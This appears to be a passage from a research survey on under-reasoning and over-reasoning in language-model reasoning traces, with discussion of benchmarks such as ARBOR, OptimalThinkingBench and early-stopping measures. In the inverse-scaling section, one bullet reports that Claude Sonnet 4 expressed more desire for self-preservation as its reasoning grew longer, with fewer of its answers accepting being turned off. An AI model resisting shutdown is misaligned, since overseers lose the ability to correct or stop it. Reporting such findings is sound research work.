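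Counting steps also misses a jump inside a longer trace. Nyandwi and colleagues use a "shortcut" label to catch these jumps. They label two related faults separately: a lucky guess, in which wrong or irrelevant reasoning leads to the right answer, and a rationalization, in which the model seems to settle on an answer first and then make up reasons for it.

People sometimes call a trace rushed when the model seems to settle on its answer too soon. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures something close to this by checking whether a model's confidence rises steadily through the trace. In 100 traces on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, 37.3% of the prematurely confident traces contained a shortcut, compared with 11.8% of the others, though that was only two of 17 traces. With a less strict cutoff for steadily rising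 confidence, the counts were 29 of 71 and 4 of 29, still about a threefold difference.

Early confidence can be justified when a question needs little reasoning, as with recall questions. Boppana and colleagues could read DeepSeek-R1's answers to such questions from its activations near the start of the trace. On a game like Countdown, the model has to search for a solution, so confidence before the search has little basis. In one example in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), a model writes that it will search for a solution, then calls its first attempt correct without checking it.

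### Promising lines dropped too early

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) studied long traces from reasoning models such as QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, these models' wrong answers used 225% more tokens than their right answers and switched between lines of reasoning 418% more often. Models without long reasoning wrote about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

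Hard problems could explain the difference, since they lead to more attempts and more errors. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the models had given up on approaches that would have worked. They had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, split each trace where the line of reasoning really changed, often at a word like "alternatively". They then gave each piece to two further models, together with the problem and its correct answer, and asked whether the piece could lead to that answer. They counted it as a correct thought if either model was fully confident that it could.

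They used these judgments to compute an underthinking score for wrong answers. For the $i$-th of $N$ wrong answers, let $T_i$ be the total number of tokens and $\hat{T}_i$ the number up to the end of the first correct thought. The score is

$$\text{underthinking score} = \text{average over the } N \text{ wrong answers of } \frac{T_i - \hat{T}_i}{T_i}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote in its first 411 tokens that two equations described ellipses and could be set equal. It then kept switching approaches through 25 thoughts and 7,681 tokens, and ended with a guess. The score for this trace is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.946. If a trace contains no correct thought, $\hat{T}_i$ equals $T_i$ and the score is 0, because the model seems not to have understood the problem and had no promising approach to abandon.

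A model can therefore under-reason even in a long trace. In the ellipse trace, the model produced thousands of tokens that didn't help, but not the few hundred it needed to finish its first idea. The trace's length alone would suggest over-reasoning.

More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, but errors by the judges could account for much of this. In a test on 90 final thoughts, the judges approved about 18% of those that had led to wrong answers. If they made this mistake independently on each thought, a trace with six bad thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that they called correct. Their mistakes on a single problem are probably not independent, which would lower that chance, but many traces had more than six thoughts, which would raise it.

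Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence by making switching less likely. They lowered the scores that determine the probability of words like "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, without retraining the models.

| Model and test | Switching words per trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
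| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, so some of the switches were probably harmful. But the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching, and removing more than half of DeepSeek-R1's switching words raised its accuracy by only one point. If frequent switching were the main cause of the errors, larger reductions should have produced larger gains.

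### Tracking the state of the reasoning

A switch is premature only if the abandoned line could still have worked, which depends on everything the model has established so far. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reconstructs what the model has established at each step. A language model labels each step by what it does, such as deriving a result, assuming a case, checking something or ruling a case out. A program that uses no language model then builds a tree from the labels, in which each assumption opens a new branch. Because the tasks are puzzles with exact rules, the program can also calculate whether a result follows from what the reasoning model has established and whether a correct solution can still be reached from a given branch.

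In one puzzle about who lives in which house, Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it dropped the second case, which could still have led to the solution. At step 112 it correctly ruled out the first case, and at step 113 it moved on. A detector that looks for words like "alternatively" marks both steps 86 and 113, but only the switch at step 86 was premature. Across all the tasks, half of the switches marked by such words left a branch that could no longer lead to the solution, so penalizing those words would discourage justified switches about as often as premature ones.

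Li and colleagues applied the method to 11,718 Qwen3-8B traces on house puzzles, the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24) and planning problems such as restacking blocks. The table shows how many traces contained each failure and the odds ratio for a wrong answer. A ratio of 2 means that traces with the failure have twice the odds of a wrong answer as traces without it, for the same task and trace length. The last column compares only traces for the same problem.

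| Failure | Share of traces | Odds ratio, same task | Odds ratio, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a branch that could still succeed | 47% | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| Derives a result that the established facts do not permit | 74% | 2.90 | 4.57 |
| Records a check as passed or failed when the established facts show otherwise | 48% | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Commits to an answer that contradicts the facts or the task | 7% | 10.12 | 10.25 |

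The odds ratio in the last row is so high largely by definition, because committing to an unacceptable answer usually means giving a wrong one. It fell to 2.11 when Li and colleagues counted only commitments that the model later revised. All the unsupported deductions together had an odds ratio of 4.68.

Neither ratio for abandoned branches differs clearly from 1. Abandoning a branch mostly wasted tokens. The median trace spent about a fifth of its length elsewhere before returning to the branch or ending. The model often returned or found the answer another way. Unsupported results were more harmful because the model seldom noticed them. On the house puzzles, the model never checked 59% of them, and its first later check caught only 5%. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on an unsupported result, compared with 1% of correct ones.

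This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' emphasis on abandonment, but the evidence that abandonment is harmless is weak. Expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR had marked as abandonment or as dropping a subgoal, compared with 78% of those it had marked as unsupported deductions. Wrong labels tend to pull an odds ratio towards 1, which can hide harm. Comparing traces of equal length also hides any harm that abandonment does by making a trace longer. All the traces came from one family of models working on puzzles, where dropping an idea may do less harm than in a competition problem.

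ARBOR's unsupported deductions also overlap only partly with skipped steps. A miscalculation counts as an unsupported deduction even if the model skipped nothing. If the model leaps to a conclusion that follows from the established facts, ARBOR doesn't mark it, though a judge looking for shortcuts might. The high odds ratios therefore show that false conclusions are dangerous, but skipping steps is only one way of reaching them.

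### Where the likeness to underfitting holds

A straight line underfits a year of temperatures because it can't bend, and it misses in much the same way whichever days are sampled. A transformer that must count ones without writing anything has a similar limit. It gets the same information from the two strings with 98 and 103 ones, so it is equally likely to answer "yes" to both. Taking the most common of a thousand answers would not help, because that answer would be the same for both strings and wrong for one. This error is bias caused by too little capacity. Writing more steps removes it, just as adding terms to a polynomial lets the curve bend.

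However, extra steps don't always supply the missing capacity, so a model that lacks it hasn't necessarily stopped too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested models on puzzles that require tracking the exact order of items through many moves. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, and fine-tuning on traces of the best length raised it by 0.9. Models that could run programs solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles, while those that relied on written reasoning solved 17% to 42%.

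Under-reasoning resembles underfitting less when a capable model stops early. GPT-5.2 jumped to wrong totals with its internal reasoning off but could count with it on, whereas a straight line can't fit a curve under any setting. If under-reasoning were mainly a lack of capacity, it should also become rarer as models grow. In ARBOR's comparison of three Qwen3 models, unsupported results became rarer between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters but not between 8 and 32 billion, and the rate of abandoned branches didn't clearly change at either step.

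Errors by capable models are also less systematic. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 38.3% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, but at least one of 16 attempts was right on 62.7% of them. The model could therefore solve many problems that it sometimes got wrong. Choosing the most common of the 16 answers raised accuracy only to 44.6%. These failures have many causes besides early stopping, but they mix bias and variance, whereas underfitting is mainly bias.

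A capable model that stops early more closely resembles a training run stopped too soon. The predictor could have represented the pattern, and more training of the same kind would fix the problem. This comparison suits a trace that is merely too short, but it fits less well when the model abandons a line of reasoning, because the model may write thousands more tokens without returning to it. On ARBOR's planning problems, Qwen3-8B never returned to 78% of the viable branches it had dropped.

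## Traces that continue past the answer

In 2024, before reasoning models were common, Chiang and Lee looked for over-reasoning on questions that need no reasoning. They took 3,500 problems from GSM8K and removed the final sentence of each, which asks for the unknown quantity. They then had ChatGPT write a new question asking for a number already stated in the problem. They kept the 2,978 questions that GPT-4 answered with that number and called the set GSM8K-Zero. In one, John has been writing a book every two months for 20 years, and the question is how many years he has been writing.

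Any calculation is redundant here, so Chiang and Lee searched the answers for symbols such as ×, + and =.

| Model | Answers with calculations | Accuracy without calculations | Accuracy with calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude-2 | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% |

A smaller Llama-2 model calculated that John had been writing for 10 years. But the table doesn't prove that calculating caused the errors. Chiang and Lee estimate that about 15% of the questions were faulty, and a faulty question could lead a model both to calculate and to give an answer that is marked wrong.

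Adding a sentence that let the models skip the steps on simple questions gave better evidence. Llama-2-70b-chat then calculated in 54.4% of its answers, and its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 73.3%. Claude-2 also calculated much less often, but its accuracy hardly changed (88.4% to 88.5%). The extra steps therefore seem to have made Llama-2 less accurate and only lengthened Claude-2's answers.

Chiang and Lee blamed the reward models used in training, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They had no access to those reward models, so they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to choose between a long answer with calculations and a single line that gave the correct number. ChatGPT consistently chose the long answer even when it was wrong, and GPT-4 chose it in 34% of those cases. The single line was unusually bare, which may have exaggerated the preference for the long answer.

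This explanation suits the chatbots of 2023 better than reasoning models, whose long traces come largely from rewards for correct final answers. But reasoning models still write at length on easy problems. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote an average of 320 words on first-grade arithmetic problems with thinking on and 47 with it off. Its accuracy was 100% with thinking on and 97.4% with it off.

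### Finding the first sufficient prefix

Most questions need some reasoning, so researchers have to find where the necessary part of a trace ends. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) does this by making the model answer after every step.

They split a finished trace at its line breaks into steps $u_1, \dots, u_N$. The prefix $t_{\le i}$ contains the first $i$ steps, and $t_{\le 0}$ is empty. After each prefix they add a sentence in which the model seems to announce that it "suddenly got the answer", followed by the opening of a final answer that the model has to complete. A second model extracts the answer, written $A(t_{\le i})$. If $y$ is the correct answer, the first sufficient prefix ends at step

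$$\tau = \min\{\, i : A(t_{\le i}) = y \,\}.$$

Everything after step $\tau$ counts as over-reasoning. It is verbose if the full trace still gives the correct answer, $A(t_{\le N}) = y$, and harmful if it doesn't, $A(t_{\le N}) \neq y$. If no prefix gives the correct answer, $\tau$ is infinite and the trace contains neither kind. The harmful rate $H$ is the share of all questions in a set $D$ on which the model had the right answer at some prefix and ended with a wrong one:

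$$H = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\tau < \infty \text{ and } A(t_{\le N}) \neq y\big].$$

In one trace about a picture of bricks, the model's forced answer was 6, which was correct. The model then claimed incorrectly that two bricks were missing on the right side, and finished with 5. This is harmful over-reasoning because the extra text changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If the model had gone on describing the picture and still answered 6, the extra text would have been verbose but not harmful.

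Caldarella and colleagues used six benchmarks to test five models that reason about images. The first sufficient prefix usually came near the start of the trace and was often empty. The harmful rate was 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on free-form ones. Among the text-only models they also tested, Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 steps on AIME 2025 problems, but its first sufficient prefixes averaged 29.9 steps.

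Stopping each trace at its first correct prefix would raise VL-Rethinker's accuracy from 73.0% to 84.9% on MathVista, a set of math questions with images, and Qwen3's from 55.8% to 77.9% on the science questions of GPQA. These gains of 11.9 and 22.1 points equal the harmful rate $H$ by definition. Ideal stopping gets credit for every question with at least one correct prefix, so the questions it adds are exactly those that have a correct prefix but whose full traces end wrong.

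Stopping this way requires knowing the answer, so Caldarella and colleagues also tried a rule that stops once the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and $H$.

| Stopping rule | Average steps | Accuracy | $H$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% | 76.6% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% | 82.7% |
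| Same answer for 2 steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% | 77.3% |

They conclude that early stopping reduces verbose over-reasoning but not the harmful kind. The last column casts doubt on the conclusion about harmful over-reasoning. The sum is the share of questions with at least one correct prefix, and cutting a trace short can only remove prefixes, so the sum should stay the same or fall. It rises, so the rows must differ in something besides the stopping point, and the higher $H$ may have nothing to do with stopping early.

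Caldarella and colleagues also compare two separately trained models. DualMind-VLM, which decides whether a question needs reasoning, wrote about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker and was about as accurate. Its harmful rate was 8.6%, against 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. This is some evidence that shorter reasoning and less harm can go together, although the models also differ in other ways.

### Lucky guesses

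A correct prefix doesn't have to mean that the model had worked out the answer. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and guesses afresh at each of ten prefixes, the last of which is the full trace. The chance that at least one guess is right is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

The model's final answer is right 25% of the time, so the harmful rate would be 94% − 25% = 69%. The model would seem to discard the correct answer on most questions, even though it never knew which answer was correct.

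Real models don't make a fresh guess at every step, but their traces give them far more than ten chances to reach the right answer. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 steps. It answered 44.2% of the questions wrongly, and on half of these, at least one prefix of the trace had produced the right option out of four. Producing the right option once in so many steps is weak evidence that the model had solved the problem.

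Caldarella and colleagues reply that if the early correct answers were luck, the harmful rate should be higher on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to succeed. They found a higher rate on free-form questions instead. This is a good argument against blind guessing, especially on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and Qwen3's harmful rate was 33.3%. But a model can also switch between two plausible answers, even on a free-form question. The free-form questions may also have been harder, or have led to longer traces with more prefixes to test.

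They also repeated the procedure with different random seeds, different wording for the forced answer and a different model to extract it. The questions kept roughly the same order from earliest solved to latest. The measure is therefore repeatable, but a given early answer may still have been luck, because some questions are consistently easier to guess.

Finally, they compare ideal stopping with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is right. They take the comparison as further evidence that the correct answer is often present partway through a trace and missing at the end. But ideal stopping, which scores a trace at its first correct prefix, is itself a kind of pass@k with the prefixes as the attempts. Both measures reward lucky guesses, so their agreement can't rule out luck.

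A simple precaution would be to ignore answers that don't last. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of Qwen3 traces. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per trace. They therefore accept a new answer only after it has held for $k$ sentences in a row. In the guessing example, requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the chance of a false success from 94% to about 10%.

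### Continuing again from the same point

A more direct test is to return to a point where the model had the right answer and let it continue from there several times. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the probability that the model would be right if it answered at that point from the probability that it will be right if it continues. Stopping helps only when the first probability is higher.

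Researchers took reasoning traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and forced an answer every 512 tokens. From each trace, they selected the first point, up to token 2,048, where the forced answer was correct, regardless of how the trace ended. This gave 379 points, and they sampled four new continuations from each.

Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. From 348 of the starting points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Twelve of the original traces had ended with a wrong answer, but 47.9% of the new continuations from their starting points ended with the right one. So even in traces where the prefix method would count continuing as harmful, resampling the next tokens often led to the right answer. Some of the starting answers may also have been lucky guesses, which would make the true harm smaller still.

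The harm is more common on some problems than others, though. When the same model solved each of 367 problems eight times, five problems showed the loss in at least five of the eight traces, which would almost never happen by chance. The ten worst problems accounted for 40% of all traces with the loss.

Stopping every trace at its best checkpoint, which requires knowing the answers, would raise accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, far less than the gains Caldarella and colleagues calculate. They used different models and tasks, but they also tested every line, which gives more chances to find an answer that is correct by luck. When Zhou and colleagues varied the spacing on 240 traces, they counted five harmful cases with a test every 1,024 tokens, five at 512 and seven at 256. An increase with more frequent testing is what we would expect from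 luck, but these counts are too small to show how many cases line-by-line testing would add.

Forced answers can also mislead in the opposite direction. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming to have found an error and naming a wrong answer. The model was then right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer at once and 93.6% of the time when it could continue, which is almost the same as without the insertion. A forced answer may therefore follow the latest line of the trace, as it did in Garcia's corruption tests, even when the model would reject that line if it continued.

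Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, found a similar contrast on MATH-500. When Qwen3-32B was forced to answer after the first 10% of its trace, it was right on 34% of the problems. When it continued freely from the same point, at least six of eight continuations reached the right answer on 70% of the problems. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the forced answer was 50 instead of −50, and it still lacked the minus sign 80% of the way through the trace. The forced-answer test can therefore place the first sufficient prefix too late as well as too early.

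Wang and Zhu infer that 52% to 88% of tokens come after the answer is recoverable, but this overstates the waste. A model that continues freely from an early prefix can do all the remaining reasoning, so its success may show only that it can solve the problem. A prefix is sufficient only if the model can answer from it without further reasoning.

### What the extra text consists of

Much of the extra text doesn't change the answer. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the trace on only 32% of questions, and that it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Some of those traces had settled on a wrong answer, so not all of this text is over-reasoning.

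*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* introduces an analyzer called TRACE to study what models do after reaching an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides each trace into sub-thoughts, each a complete piece of reasoning that proposes an answer. It then labels each sub-thought as verifying the previous answer, correcting it, returning to an earlier line of reasoning, trying another method or straying from the problem. TRACE draws a graph in which each distinct answer is a point and each labeled move is an arrow, then combines the graphs for similar questions.

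The analysis found two patterns, called Explorer and Late Landing. An Explorer moves among several answers, and can reach the correct one at almost any stage and then abandon it. A Late Lander reaches the correct answer through successive corrections and then verifies it repeatedly. Qwen3-235B-A22B was the only Explorer among the four models analyzed. It was also less accurate than five smaller Qwen3 models on one of the main tasks, which asks for the date a given number of days after another date. Its exploring may therefore be more a trait of that model than of large models in general.

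TRACE defines overthinking as continuing after the gain from one more sub-thought has fallen below a chosen threshold. The researchers average this gain over many questions, so a lucky answer on one has little influence. On the date questions, they set the limit at eight sub-thoughts. Stopping there raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy from 52.9% with full traces to 63.3%. Qwen3-32B, a Late Lander, gained only one point (83.8% to 84.8%). The researchers chose the limit after seeing these results, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

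They then tried a rule that needs no answer key: stop after two verifications in a row. This halved the length of both models' traces and raised the Explorer's accuracy to 62.2%, but it lowered the Late Lander's from 83.8% to 68.9%. Waiting for a third verification brought the Late Lander back to 80.2% and still cut about 40% of the words. Repeated checking evidently corrects many traces that are still wrong, even though it looks like waste in traces that are already right.

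Caldarella and colleagues examined the harmful cases separately. They had a judge model take 4,842 traces that had lost a correct answer and classify what went wrong after the last correct prefix as a visual, calculation or logical error. Calculation errors were never the most common for any pairing of model and benchmark. Visual errors reached 73.8% in one pairing and logical errors 70.9% in another. The logical category is broad, since it includes every unjustified change of answer that doesn't involve the image or a calculation. If the last correct answer was a guess, the judge was explaining why the model lost an answer it had no grounds for.

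### Tasks that get worse with longer reasoning

On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning seldom hurts. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that models stayed accurate on several of them, so they designed tasks to make longer reasoning fail. They describe five failures:

- Claude models became distracted by irrelevant information.
- OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but overfitted to the way a problem was framed.
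- Some models moved from sensible assumptions to misleading correlations.
- All models had trouble staying focused on logic puzzles with many constraints.
- Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation, with the share of answers that accepted being turned off falling from 60% to 47%.

The distraction experiment uses 2,500 very easy counting questions, and the answer to all of them is 2. In one, the model has an apple and an orange, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are of particular varieties, and the model must say how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When Gema and colleagues sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for the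 shortest answers to 30% for the longest. In this second comparison, the model determined the length of its own answers, so confusion may have caused both the long traces and the errors.

In the traces, the models often reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. Gema and colleagues also noticed that the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible when most questions contain only the information needed to answer them.

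Models get questions about obscure facts wrong for a different reason. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models without access to search. For most of them, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and in several it led to more false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered falsely rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b the increase was 25 points.

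These models' new errors mostly did not replace correct answers. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. This failure can occur even when no prefix leads to a correct answer, so the prefix method would miss it. A few models gave fewer false answers with more reasoning. Grok-3 mini did so mainly because it declined more often.

Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias in the traces. In one, gpt-oss-20b writes that someone received an honor "maybe in 2005", makes up supporting details, and ends up expressing fairly high confidence in that year, which is wrong. They also report that the wrong answer first appears 17% of the way through a trace at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens. It also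 recurred more often at high effort, which is stronger evidence of confirmation bias.

They also explain why accuracy stays flat. Let $c$ be a question, $A$ its correct answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ the answer it gives after any amount of reasoning. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Reasoning without outside sources can only process what the model already contains, so

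$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A; \hat{p} \mid c).$$

If the fact is one of $m$ equally likely possibilities, it follows that

$$P(\hat{R} \neq A \mid c) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A; \hat{p} \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

For a birthday that the model has never encountered, $I$ is 0 and $m$ is 365, so the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. This limit doesn't apply when a model can look things up. With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on hard retrieval questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced its false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, it used nearly 20 times as many tokens but was no more accurate, and its false answers rose by over 10 points.

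### Which of these failures look like overfitting

Verbose over-reasoning is plain waste. It costs time and money, but unlike overfitting it adds no error.

The fruit questions come closer to overfitting, because irrelevant details in the wording caused errors in some models. Using every number in the prompt is a little like bending a curve towards every temperature in the sample. But irrelevant details don't always make longer reasoning harmful. GSM-IC, a set of grade-school problems with irrelevant sentences added, was one of the benchmarks on which longer reasoning did no harm.

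OpenAI's o3 had a problem that looks like overfitting in the ordinary sense. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the famous puzzle and applied its complicated solution. When the questions contained more distractors, o3 became more accurate, apparently because the puzzle was harder to recognize. It would have overfitted to the problems it saw in training, so the fault was there before the trace began, and a longer trace only gives the model more room to carry out the memorized solution.

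The traces with invented details about 2005 resemble a model fitting its own earlier steps, since the model treats a tentative guess as evidence for what follows. But many of the extra errors on knowledge questions come from a greater willingness to answer, which can increase without the model fitting anything more closely.

The closest match to overfitting in form comes from a statistical prediction task. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving the model 8 or 16 examples of real students largely corrected this, much as more data helps an overfitted predictor.

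Yet without those examples, the prompt contained no sample of grades whose chance patterns the model could have copied. It seems to have reasoned its way to a plausible theory about sleep and stress. Its predictions for 500 students shifted in the same direction, so much of the error is probably bias, whereas the error from overfitting is mainly variance. The logic puzzles fit the comparison better in this respect, because a model's approach to the same puzzle varied. Sometimes it worked through the constraints in order, and sometimes it tested one possibility after another and doubted deductions it had already made. The longest traces tended to be of the second kind.

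## Benchmarks that score too little and too much reasoning together

A model can score well for avoiding over-reasoning by never reasoning. In the 2025 results of *OptimalThinkingBench*, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on easy questions, 85.1 to 78.6, because it wrote no reasoning trace and the score falls as traces get longer. But on hard problems, Llama was right only 3.5% of the time, compared with 65.0% for o3. A test of hard problems alone would miss over-reasoning. Magistral Small solved 42.9% of the hard problems, but it wrote an average of 3,303 thinking tokens on the easy questions and scored 6.4 there.

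Researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University released the benchmark in August 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It combines results from an easy half and a hard half into one score.

### Easy questions and hard puzzles

The easy half covers 72 domains, from history to mining engineering. Llama-4-Maverick wrote the questions and their answers in four formats: a number, a multiple-choice option, a short phrase or a paragraph. The same model then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept a question only if all eight answers matched the original answer. This left 1,440 questions, five in each format for each domain. A later version adds simple mathematics problems.

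Eight matching answers show that a question is easy for Llama-4-Maverick, but the question may still have another right answer besides the stored one. For example, when asked which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from UV radiation, a model went back and forth between the ozone layer and the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer, and chose the stratosphere. The paper presents this as an error caused by overthinking because the stored answer is "ozone layer", but the question is arguably flawed.

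For the hard half, the researchers started with 100 kinds of task from Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate problems and check the answers. They kept a task only if the small Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on beat the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking off by a set margin, which the paper gives as 10 points in one place and 30 in another. Eleven tasks passed, including mazes, Go problems, letter counting and swapping knights on a chessboard. Each has 50 questions, for a total of 550, and the later version adds hard mathematics problems. The paper reports that large models without thinking often do worse on this half than small models with it, but the selection partly guarantees that result.

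### Scoring two invented models

On the easy half, the benchmark uses overthinking-adjusted accuracy. At a threshold of $t$ tokens, an answer counts only if it is correct and the model used fewer than $t$ thinking tokens:

$$\text{OAA}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[k_i < t],$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ is its number of thinking tokens. A low threshold would give most reasoning models 0 and a high one would hardly penalize long traces, so the benchmark averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1,000. This average is the area under the curve, or AUC. A correct answer with 300 thinking tokens counts at the 70% of thresholds above 300, so it earns 0.7 points. In general,

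$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k_i}{1000}\right).$$

The hard half uses plain accuracy with no deduction for length. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two halves:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{AUC} \cdot \text{Acc}_{\text{hard}}}{\text{AUC} + \text{Acc}_{\text{hard}}}.$$

Suppose Model A uses no thinking tokens. It answers 95% of the easy questions correctly, so its AUC is 95, and it solves 15% of the hard problems. Its score is 2 × 95 × 15 / 110 = 25.9. Model B uses 800 thinking tokens on every easy question and gets 98% right, so its AUC is 98 × 0.2 = 19.6. It solves 55% of the hard problems, so its score is 2 × 19.6 × 55 / 74.6 = 28.9.

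An ordinary average would give Model A 55 points and Model B 37.3, even though Model A fails 85% of the hard problems. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of a model's two scores, so a strong score on one half can't make up for a weak score on the other. A model that matched A on the easy questions and B on the hard ones would have a harmonic mean of 69.7.

### The published scores

These results are from 2025. "Thinking tokens" gives the average for the easy half.

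| Model | Thinking tokens | Easy AUC | Hard accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |

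The paper's introduction gives scores of 72.7 for o3 and 62.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but o3 ranks first either way. In the full table, only four of the 33 entries score above 50. Qwen3-8B scores almost the same in its thinking and non-thinking modes, losing points for too much reasoning in the first and too little in the second.

Superficial features of a question often make a model think longer. Qwen3 models wrote about 42 more thinking tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. Models also thought longer when the answer was a number, even if the question asked for a simple fact.

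The published table stops at models from 2025, but tests of a newer model on other questions show a similar contrast between easy and hard ones. *ThinkJev* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B with thinking off and with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking. In these October 2026 results, thinking raised accuracy from 60.7% to 85.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but only from 85.0% to 86.4% on BANKING77, a simple classification task.

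### Do shorter traces cause under-reasoning?

The benchmark's researchers tested five published methods for shortening traces, in six combinations of model and method. Accuracy on the hard half fell in five of the six. L1, which trains a model to keep to a length limit, caused the largest loss. It cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on the easy questions by 45% but lowered the model's accuracy on the hard half from 47.7% to 34.6%. The final score still rose in four of the six combinations because the easy half improved so much.

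AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose between thinking and not thinking, was the exception. It raised the final score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 24.5 to 38.3, and accuracy on the hard half rose slightly, from 23.6% to 25.4%. These gains may not carry over to other models. When *Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AdaptThink on Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the hard half fell from 34.3% to 18.8%.

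Simpler measures did less damage. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their thinking on easy questions by 23% without lowering accuracy on them, and lowered their score on the hard half by 1.1 points. A router, a separate model that decides whether each question needs thinking, raised the Qwen3 models' average score from about 24 to 46.9. A perfect router would have reached 61.2.

### Training against both failures

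Singh and colleagues try to prevent both under-reasoning and over-reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight traces for each mathematics problem, and the share that reach the right answer is used to estimate how easy the problem is for that model. The method then shortens each trace by deleting the steps the model draws on least when it finishes thinking, as measured by attention weights, and it deletes more on easy problems than on hard ones. The model answers again from the shortened trace, and training uses a mixture of original and shortened traces.

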